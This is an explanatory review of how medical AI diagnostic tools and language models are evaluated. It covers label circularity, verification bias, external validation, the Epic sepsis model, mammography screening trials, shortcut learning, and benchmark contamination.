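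Even a partial overlap between the tool's errors and the database's can raise the tool's apparent sensitivity. The 95% tool gives 950 false alarms among the 19,000 healthy people. If 190 of those, instead of 19, fall on people whom the database wrongly records as ill, the tool's apparent sensitivity rises from 68% to 82%, even though the tool is no more accurate than before.

A tool can easily learn a database's mistakes if its training labels came from the same process as its test labels. A model trained on ChestX-ray14 could learn to call air under the skin "emphysema", and that answer would mostly be scored as correct on other images from ChestX-ray14. Oakden-Rayner warns that this can go unnoticed, with the model testing well but performing poorly in the clinic. Testing on held-back cases doesn't expose the problem, because their labels have the same kind of errors.

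### Circularity in genetics

Geneticists have studied this problem in unusual detail. Much of their work concerns classifiers of missense variants, DNA changes that swap one building block of a protein for another. Developers often train and test these classifiers on the same databases, such as ClinVar.

Grimm, Azencott and colleagues (2015), in *The evaluation of tools used to predict the impact of missense variants*, compared ten tools on five datasets and described two ways such comparisons can become circular. In variant-level circularity, some test variants are also in the training data. In gene-level circularity, the test variants are new but come from genes in the training data. Suppose all the recorded variants in one gene are harmful and all those in another are harmless. A tool could classify every test variant correctly by recognising its gene, but it would then give the wrong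 answer for a patient with a harmless variant in the first gene. Grimm and colleagues found that tools with these problems could rank as the most accurate, ahead even of optimised combinations of tools.

Later work supports both concerns. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Performance of Prediction Algorithms* tested seven predictors in 2022 and found that all scored notably better, and ranked in a different order, when the test included variants from their training data. *Enhancing missense variant pathogenicity prediction with protein language models using VariPred* has results that bear on gene-level circularity. On a correlation scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the well-known tool FATHMM scored 0.33 on genes whose variants all had the same label, but 0.18 on genes with a mixture of harmful and harmless variants. The two sets differ in other ways, so circularity may not explain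 the whole drop, but *Beware of circularity* found that a version of FATHMM relied mostly on the labels of neighbouring variants.

The overlap is hard to remove. *Clinical significance of genetic variation in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*, a 2022 comparison on inherited heart disease, couldn't remove all of it because several predictors had been trained on variants from a licensed database that their developers weren't free to disclose. Overlap can also arise less obviously, through a predictor's inputs. Laboratories can classify a variant as benign solely because more than 5% of people carry it, so a predictor that uses population frequency as an input is already given part of the answer.

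A predictor can also influence the database it is checked against, because laboratories may count its output as evidence when they classify a variant. *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data* notes that guidelines from 2015 mostly limited this evidence to a supporting role, but newer recommendations let some tools count for more. If a laboratory misclassifies a variant because of a predictor's mistake and submits the result to ClinVar, a later check against ClinVar will count that mistake as a correct answer. Excluding the predictor's training data from the check can't fix this, because the classification may have appeared after training ended.

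One way to avoid this circularity is to test predictors against laboratory experiments. In deep mutational scanning, researchers make thousands of versions of a protein and measure how well each one works, without using any clinical labels. Livesey and Marsh (2025), in *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays*, compared 97 predictors with such data for 36 human proteins. One of the 53 predictors trained on clinical labels ranked first for only seven proteins, whereas one of the 38 that had used no human population data ranked first for 20. This suggests that circularity had made some of the clinically trained tools look more accurate than they were. Among predictors that hadn't trained on clinical variants, rankings based on the experiments closely matched those based on clinical classifications, so the experiments do seem to measure something relevant.

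The experiments also have weaknesses. An assay may measure a function of the protein that has nothing to do with the disease. For proteins with several sets of results, Livesey and Marsh chose the set that agreed best with the predictors overall, which probably makes them all look a little better. Suitable assays existed for only a minority of proteins in 2017, according to *Variant effect prediction tools assessed using independent, functional assay-based datasets*.

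### Genome in a Bottle and the missing answers

A database can also mislead by leaving out hard cases. The Genome in a Bottle consortium publishes reference answers for variant callers, which are programs that turn raw sequencing data into a list of a person's DNA variants. Many of them now use machine learning. The consortium's most widely used sample, HG002, comes from one man. Hansen, Dwarshuis and colleagues (2026) report in *A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics* that the best programs approach 0.999 on the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and has a maximum of 1. But version 4.2.1 of the benchmark left out both sex chromosomes and 12% of the rest of the genome, mainly regions with repeats, duplications or large structural differences. These features make the regions hard for the programs to analyze and made them hard for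 the benchmark's builders too.

Gaps in a benchmark can have a large effect on scores. *Benchmarking challenging small variants with linked and long reads* reports that the consortium increased its coverage of the non-sex chromosomes in a standard reference genome from 85% to 92%. In one set of results from short-read sequencing, the larger benchmark revealed eight times as many missed variants as the old one. The 2023 review *Genomic variant benchmark* mentions 395 medically relevant genes that were each at most 90% covered by the benchmark. The 2025 benchmark described in *Small variant benchmark from a complete assembly of X and Y chromosomes* covers most of the X chromosome but omits G6PD, which laboratories often test because some variants make certain malaria drugs dangerous.

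Hansen and colleagues assembled nearly all of HG002's genome and found no detectable errors in 99.4% of it. They could reliably compare the new version with the old benchmark at about 2.66 billion positions, and found only 219 differences there, nearly all of them errors in the old one. Another 1,015 differences lay in duplicated stretches where the old benchmark probably shouldn't have included an answer. Unlike the chest X-ray labels, then, the answers in Genome in a Bottle were almost all correct, and the high scores were misleading because of what the benchmark omitted. The new benchmark isn't completely independent of the tools either, since the team excluded some doubtful regions that machine-learning callers had flagged, but these make up only about 0.01% of the genome. A bigger limitation is that it still covers only one person's genome.

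### Verification bias

Patients can be missing in a similar way. A definitive test is often invasive or expensive, so doctors give it only to people whom an earlier test flagged. This creates verification bias. In breast screening, for example, doctors would not biopsy a woman whose mammogram looks normal.

Suppose that 100 women in a screening programme have cancer. Radiologists flag 80, and biopsies confirm the disease. The other 20 go home, and the database records them as healthy. An AI tool reads the same mammograms and flags 72 of the 80, so its apparent sensitivity is 90%. If it also flags all 20 women the radiologists missed, its true sensitivity is 92%. If it flags none of them, its true sensitivity is 72%. The apparent figure is 90% either way, and every missed cancer the tool finds is counted as a false alarm. The radiologists have an apparent sensitivity of 100% because the database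 records only the cancers they found, so no tool can have a higher apparent sensitivity than theirs.

### What the remedies assume

Long-term follow-up is the usual remedy for verification bias. Chalkidou and colleagues recommend biopsy for women with a positive screening result and several years of follow-up for the others, to catch cancers that appear between screening rounds. They say this reduces the bias but does not remove it. Follow-up depends on patients staying in contact, on missed cancers becoming apparent in time, and on cancers found later having been present at the scan. A slow-growing tumour may never be diagnosed, in which case a tool's correct detection of it is counted as a false alarm. A tumour that began after the scan is counted as a miss, although no tool could have detected it.

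Adjudication means asking further experts to settle a disputed diagnosis. If three readers are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority vote is right 97% of the time. But if all three misread the same scans, perhaps because the tumour is hidden behind the heart, the majority is still right only 90% of the time. Chalkidou and colleagues advise against dropping cases the panel can't agree on, since that would leave out borderline patients.

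The choice of cases sent to the panel also matters. Yamagishi (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, used GPT-5.4 to re-read 24,434 reports from CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans. Radiologists reviewed a sample of 97 general disagreements between the model and the database and sided with the model in 72. This is an efficient way to find bad labels, but it can't find mistakes that the model and the database share. If a developer corrected a test set by reviewing only the cases where its tool disagreed with the record, the tool's score could only go up. Yamagishi also had radiologists label 100 randomly chosen reports, which avoids this problem, although the reference was still the report and not the scan.

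Latent-class models treat the true diagnosis as unknown and estimate it, along with each reader's error rates, from the pattern of agreement among readers. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, three readers can produce eight combinations of answers, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence, and a sensitivity and specificity for each reader. With two readers, there are only three independent numbers for five unknowns, so the data can't determine the unknowns without extra assumptions.

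Fytas and colleagues tried a model of this type, called Dawid–Skene, on the labels from their two radiologists. For atelectasis, its results agreed poorly with a senior radiologist's final diagnoses, with a kappa of 0.23. Counting the finding as present if either radiologist saw it gave a kappa of about 0.90. Two readers were too few for a fair test of the method, and the senior radiologist could also have been wrong.

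More readers would make the model's unknowns easier to estimate, but the standard model also assumes that readers' errors are independent among people with the same true condition. If three radiologists all miss a tumour behind the heart, their agreement counts as evidence in the model that the scan is clear and that all three are accurate. Adding an AI tool as a fourth reader could make this worse if the tool learned from radiologists' labels. More complex models allow for correlated errors, but each correlation is another unknown, so these models need more readers or an outside estimate of how often readers are wrong about the same case.

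## Does a good result on a database carry over to real patients?

A reference database describes only the patients included in it, even if every diagnosis is correct. A hospital that buys the tool will use it on different patients, with different equipment, and its staff will decide how to act on each result.

### What differs in the clinic

A reference database often has a different mix of mild and severe disease from the clinic. This can change a tool's sensitivity, because it may catch severe cases more reliably than moderate ones, as the five algorithms that NIFDC tested did. Suppose an algorithm catches 93% of severe cases and 70% of moderate ones. Its sensitivity is about 82% in a test set with equal numbers of each, but about 72% in a screening clinic where nine in ten cases are moderate. A developer who collects cases from specialist hospitals, where patients tend to arrive with advanced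 disease, can easily get the higher figure. Prevalence is also usually lower in the clinic, which reduces the positive predictive value.

Two hospitals can scan the same lung with different X-ray doses, slice thicknesses and image-processing software, and a model trained on one kind of image may do worse on the other. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a way to measure how such settings affect a lung nodule detector already in use. It points out that community hospitals lack the funding, physics resources and standardised protocols of academic centres, and mostly have no practical means of running such checks. Community hospitals' scans probably also differ most from the development data.

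A risk score depends on what staff record and when. If one hospital runs a blood test on arrival and another waits two hours, the same patient can get different scores. Database builders may discard poor-quality images, but the patients in them still need a diagnosis. A clinician may also overrule a correct flag or trust a wrong one.

### How far performance falls at other hospitals

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 83 studies that tested radiology algorithms on outside data. Of the 86 algorithms, 70 (81%) did worse on outside data than on internal data, 42 (49%) by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 21 (24%) by at least 0.10. No study characteristic the team examined was associated with the size of the loss, so there was no obvious way to predict which algorithms would transfer well. *Radiology artificial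 intelligence*, another review from 2022, found an average fall of 6% across 77 comparisons, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. Both reviews could include only published results, and developers whose tools failed badly elsewhere may not have published.

Recent reviews find similar losses. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) covers 78 studies. Only 27 of them tested the model at an outside centre, and in those accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) found a median drop in AUROC of about 0.03, but they had only six studies, and their table gives the wrong disease for one of them. Their most striking case is a neck-fracture detector whose specificity fell from 94% to 70% in older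 trauma patients, while its sensitivity barely changed. That test included only 50 patients without a fracture, so the 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

A high average sensitivity can hide large differences between studies. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, a meta-analysis from September 2026, reports a pooled sensitivity of 92% for studies with only internal validation and 90% for studies with external validation. But the 95% prediction interval for the external studies, the range in which a new study's result should fall, runs from 32% to 99%, so a hospital with only these figures would have very little idea what sensitivity to expect.

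The type of data also seems to matter. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, also from September 2026, several models that read brain scans kept their accuracy on outside data, but one voice model's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78. The balanced accuracy of a model that analysed movement and handwriting fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% when its developers tested it on a language group left out of training. This may be because brains differ less between countries than speech does.

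The newest of these reviews, *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* (November 2026), covers tools that predict whether treatment has eliminated a tumour. Between 2019 and 2026, internal AUROCs rose slightly while external ones drifted down. Developers may be fitting their models more closely to their own data, or they may be choosing tougher external tests, but the trend alone doesn't show which.

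Some of the loss comes from the decision threshold rather than from a weaker ability to tell ill people from healthy ones. Rafferty and Rajan trained models on one public chest X-ray database and tested them on others. AUROC fell much less than the measures that depend on a threshold. The model that did best on ChestX-ray14 flagged almost nobody in MIMIC-CXR, with a sensitivity of 0.1% and a specificity of 99.9%. A hospital can recover some of the lost performance by choosing its own threshold. The databases also have different labelling errors, so part of the drop may reflect disagreement between the labels.

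Another part of the gap may come from patients unlike those the model was developed on. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) describes a model tested at several hospitals in turn. At four of them, the usual comparison showed a gap between internal and external performance. When the researchers compared only patients similar to those at the development hospitals, the gap shrank or disappeared at three of the four. A developer can conclude from this that the model hasn't simply learned the quirks of its original hospitals. But prediction errors increased with dissimilarity at every site, so the result is less reassuring for a hospital whose patients really are different.

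Some products transfer well. According to AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals*, researchers tested RBfracture, a commercial tool for limb fractures, on 500 consecutive patients at each of three hospitals in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. Sensitivity was 80% to 86% and specificity 93% to 96%, and clinicians who used the tool found more fractures without raising more false alarms. But sensitivity for wrist and hand fractures was 75% at one hospital and over 90% at the other two.

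Other commercial tools vary widely in sensitivity. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) describes a test of seven companies' chest X-ray software for lung cancer on the same cohort, in which sensitivity ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%. Some of the spread may come from the companies choosing very different thresholds, but a hospital that uses the default settings gets the sensitivity those settings produce.

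### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic records software for a large share of US hospitals, released a model that calculates a sepsis risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's documentation and other vendor-linked reports put the model's AUROC at 0.76 to 0.83.

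In 2021 Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives both their findings and Epic's response. The hospital used an alert threshold of 6, which was within the range that Epic suggested. The published figures give this table:

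| | Sepsis (2,552 stays) | No sepsis (35,903 stays) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases (sensitivity 33%) and raised alerts on 18% of all stays. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. Specificity was 83% and the AUROC was 0.63.

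An alert is most useful when doctors haven't already noticed the problem. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, 7% of all sepsis cases. The Michigan team took this as evidence that the model added little to ordinary care. Epic's spokesperson, in a statement quoted by TechTarget, described the same 183 as patients the model would probably have caught and doctors might have missed. Both readings are reasonable. Earlier treatment for 183 people could be very valuable, but to find them the hospital would have had to deal with alerts on 6,971 stays, or about 38 stays for each patient.

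Epic also objected that the researchers had set a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to miss few cases, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would also have pushed sensitivity below 33%, and the AUROC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic's other objection, that the analysis left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, seems stronger, because a locally tuned version might have done better.

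The two sides also used different reference standards. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Some of the gap between 0.63 and 0.76 could therefore come from the different definitions of sepsis rather than differences between the patients.

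Later studies found further problems with the original model. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) found that the model did no better than a coin toss when restricted to data from before patients had received tests or treatment. It may have been relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. Performance can also change over time at a single hospital. When COVID-19 arrived, alerts jumped at 24 hospitals even though they had fewer patients, according to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

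Epic released a revised model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems after each had tuned the model and switched it on. It compared the sites at the threshold that gave each a sensitivity of 60%.

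| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per sepsis case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The revised model beat the original at every site. This time the results were at least as good as Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, except at Michigan, where they were very slightly lower. The model did nearly as well when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis. But a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan and not at the other three sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could end up with a quite different sensitivity.

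The last row of the table comes from a limitation of the model. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count isn't available yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that window. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. Counting those cases as misses lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

Wong and colleagues also point out that live alerts could have affected their reference standard, which counts a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient is more likely to be counted as having sepsis, and the alert is more likely to be counted as correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

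Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided this problem by studying the revised model while it ran with its scores hidden from staff. They used the untuned version on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The usual method of analysis takes each patient's highest score, either from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. When the team instead checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each hourly score, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

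The hourly analysis is closer to what a nurse would experience. The usual method discards any alert that a sepsis patient set off too early, and most patients without sepsis have little time to set off a false alert because they go home within hours. However, the hourly figure depends on choices such as the eight-hour window, and Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual scores with a 12-hour window and locally tuned models. A hospital comparing two published AUROCs for this model needs to know which method produced each.

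Sepsis models can transfer, despite Epic's difficulties. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, cites a model called Sepsis Watch that performed strongly across several health systems, though the review describes such results as uncommon.

### Breast screening with and without AI

The strongest favourable evidence comes from breast screening, where researchers have compared women's outcomes when radiologists do and don't use AI. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned women to this standard reading or to a system in which software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also showed radiologists suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

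Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found at screening in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed the women in the trial for two years in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening.

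| | With AI (53,043 women) | Standard reading (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The follow-up was mainly meant to check that they hadn't also missed more cancers. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, and AI-supported reading narrowly met that limit.

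The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If all 76 had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by much more. Many of the extra cancers were probably growing slowly. Finding them early may have helped some of those women and led to unnecessary treatment for others. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which had not spread into surrounding tissue and might never have done so. Results from later screening rounds should help clarify this, because cancers that the software found early should be missing from them.

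PRAIM, a German study, was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 463,094 women whom 119 radiologists screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software labelled some mammograms as normal. It also had a safety net, which displayed a prompt to look again if a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the software had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists chose whether to use the software, and at least one used it for 260,739 of the women.

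With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the rise was 17.6%, with a confidence interval from 5.7% to 30.8%. Radiologists using AI also recalled slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Because radiologists chose whether to use AI, the two groups may have differed in ways that the adjustment didn't capture. Several of the paper's authors worked for Vara, which makes the software, and the paper has no interval-cancer results. Still, the finding points in the same direction as MASAI's, and it comes from a different product used in ordinary practice.

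A database comparison could not have produced these results. Because of verification bias, an archive would probably have counted some of the extra cancers as false alarms, whereas radiologists in MASAI and PRAIM could recall the women and order biopsies. The results also reflect how radiologists reacted to the software, including when they ignored a correct flag or became less careful after a low score. Because MASAI was randomised, it can also show whether women do at least as well under the new system as under the old one, which is what a screening programme needs to know. But neither study tested the software alone, since a radiologist was involved throughout.

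### When the public uses a language model

Chatbot users are often patients, who may not know which details matter. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised University of Oxford experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, then named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever source they normally would.

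When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models identified a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and the right action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details, and when a model's output included several possibilities, they didn't reliably pick the right one.

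The team also checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. Scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, did not predict how well people would do with the models, and neither did conversations in which another language model played the patient. The participants were only imagining their symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully or less clearly. The models date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but a higher MedQA score wouldn't show that they do.

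### How many cleared tools have this kind of evidence?

In *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology*, Navarro-Ballester (2026) separates technical validity (accuracy on a dataset) from workflow validity (whether the tool fits into clinical work) and clinical validity (whether it changes decisions or improves patients' health). He argues that most studies of radiology AI assess only technical validity.

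In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 903 devices. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and stated for 218 (24%) that none had been done. Of the studies for those 505 devices, they identified 193 as retrospective, 41 as prospective and 12 as randomised.

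Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI medical device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. Three trials measured something patients would notice, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to function. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three registered trials of any kind.

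The "3" in the title is best read as a minimum. The team took trial numbers from the FDA's summary pages, some of which they couldn't access in full, and a summary written at clearance is unlikely to mention a trial that started later. They also searched the medical literature for device names together with outcomes such as death, complications and readmission, but not interval cancers. These methods could easily miss a trial like MASAI. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed trials and companies' unpublished studies. But even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be only about 2% of the devices.

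The evidence in Europe isn't much better. *Eleven Takeaways from New Analysis of CT-Based AI for Lung Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2026) covers 16 products with the CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the European Union. Only four of the published studies of these products, or 6.7%, were prospective, and none measured patient outcomes. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch team pinpoints key trends in radiology AI*, a growing share of European radiology products have peer-reviewed evidence, but most of the studies still address lower levels of efficacy rather than the effect on patients.

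## Can a tool score well for the wrong reasons?

A tool that loses accuracy at a new hospital may never have recognised the disease as well as its first score suggested. It may have relied on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the recorded answer in the data but is not a sign of the disease. Developers can also get inflated scores by testing on the same cases too often. A language model may score well because the test questions were in its training data or because the answer options contain clues.

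### How a shortcut raises the score

The FDA's draft guidance gives rulers in melanoma photographs as an example of a shortcut. Suppose a ruler appears in 80% of a collection's melanoma photographs and 10% of its photographs of harmless moles (the numbers are invented). During training, a model learns to use whatever differs between the two groups, and a ruler is easier to detect than a slightly irregular border. The developer then tests the model on a random fifth of the photographs, in which rulers are about as common in each group as they are in the other four fifths.

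A model that only detected rulers would have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% on this test. Nobody could tell from those figures that it had ignored the moles. It would flag every patient in a clinic that photographs every mole with a ruler, and miss every melanoma in a clinic that never uses rulers. Real models probably combine shortcuts with genuine signs of disease, so they fail less completely and the problem is harder to notice.

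### Pneumonia and COVID-19

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes neural networks trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia labels appeared on 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1% of the NIH ones. A network trained on both collections had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

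The researchers then ranked the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays by hospital alone, without using the images, and got an AUROC of 0.861. This works because about 91% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai, while 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. A network could easily use the same information, since networks trained to identify the hospital from the image were right more than 99.9% of the time for these two hospitals.

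Within each hospital, where this shortcut is useless, the jointly trained network had an AUROC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. So it didn't really get worse in Indiana. The 0.931 had overstated its ability to recognise pneumonia from the start. (The Indiana figure is imprecise, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.)

An experiment supports this explanation. Zech and colleagues built several training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall share with pneumonia at 5%. When they made pneumonia roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the internal score rose but the score at Indiana did not. The same problem can arise within a single hospital, because networks could also identify which department took an X-ray, and some departments have much sicker patients.

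Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so a model could use any difference between the sources as a shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models in the same way. They combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly from published papers and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from ChestX-ray14. They also built a second dataset in which the positive and negative X-rays came from the same region of Spain. The models had AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.992 on new images from their own datasets, but only 0.70 and 0.76 when each was tested on the other dataset.

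One of the shortcuts was the marker labeling the patient's left or right side, because its style differed between sources. In one example, the researchers pasted the marker from a positive image onto a negative one, and the predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had a much smaller effect.

*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) cites studies of tools that detected collapsed lungs by relying on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert once they have found the condition. Most hospitals use these drains, so external validation probably wouldn't reveal the shortcut. But the patients who most need the tool are those whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed, and they don't have a drain. A tool like this could score very well and be nearly useless for finding them.

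### Using the same test cases too often

If a team tests many versions of a tool on the same cases and keeps the best one, luck alone can add several percentage points to its score. Suppose a team builds 20 versions, each with a true sensitivity of 80%, and tests them all on 200 ill patients. The measured sensitivities will vary by chance around 80%, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent results is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the true value, so the team can expect its best version to score about 85%. On 200 new patients, that version would probably score about 80%.

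In practice, the 20 versions would tend to miss the same difficult patients, which makes the gain smaller. A larger test set also reduces the expected gain, to only about half a percentage point with 20,000 ill patients.

The same thing happens when 20 research groups each test one model on a public database and everyone cites the best result, even if each group ran the test only once. A sequestered test set, whose cases are hidden from developers, reduces the problem if the body that holds it limits the number of attempts. Without a limit, a developer who receives only a summary score can still submit 20 versions and keep the best.

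### Saturated and contaminated exams

Language models have improved so much since MedQA came out in 2020 that current ones get nearly full marks on many medical exams. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam, with no significant difference between any two. In *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026), GPT-5 scored 100% on a set of medical genetics questions, and GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller version, scored 98%. Tests like these are saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to show which model is better.

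Contamination, the presence of test cases or their answers in a model's training data, also makes high scores hard to interpret. Many question sets are public, and developers collect training text from the internet, so a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that mentioning a question set's name significantly raised models' accuracy on it. They suggest that the models had learned patterns specific to the sets, partly from leaked test questions.

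Outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's training data, so they have to test for contamination indirectly. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test on questions from Poland's exams for medical specialists. A language model rewrote each question in several ways, and the researchers checked whether other models could pick out the original. For GPT-5.4-nano, they estimated that between 17% and 23% of the text questions were contaminated.

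Pokrywka and colleagues consider the contamination negligible, which seems somewhat generous for a minimum of 17%. They didn't run this check on GPT-5.6, the strongest model in their study. They also warn that the method may work less well here, because its instructions normally name an established dataset and their dataset was new.

### Right answers without the image

An image-language model takes in a picture and text together, so researchers can test whether it needs the picture by removing it. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2025) did this with questions from two medical journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81% to 68% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), but only from 87% to 83% on questions from *JAMA*. Many of the questions include a case history, and a good doctor could also answer some of them from the text, so answering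 correctly without the picture isn't necessarily a fault in the model.

A stricter test uses only questions that depend on the picture. Gu and colleagues had clinicians select 175 such questions from the NEJM set, and Pokrywka and colleagues identified 140 in the Polish exams. Guessing among the five options would give 20% on either set.

| Model | Questions | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|
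| GPT-4o | NEJM | 46% | 3% |
| o4-mini | NEJM | 59% | 34% |
| o3 | NEJM | 62% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | NEJM | 66% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | NEJM | 67% | 37% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Polish exams | 47% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Polish exams | 52% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 | Polish exams | 74% | 54% |

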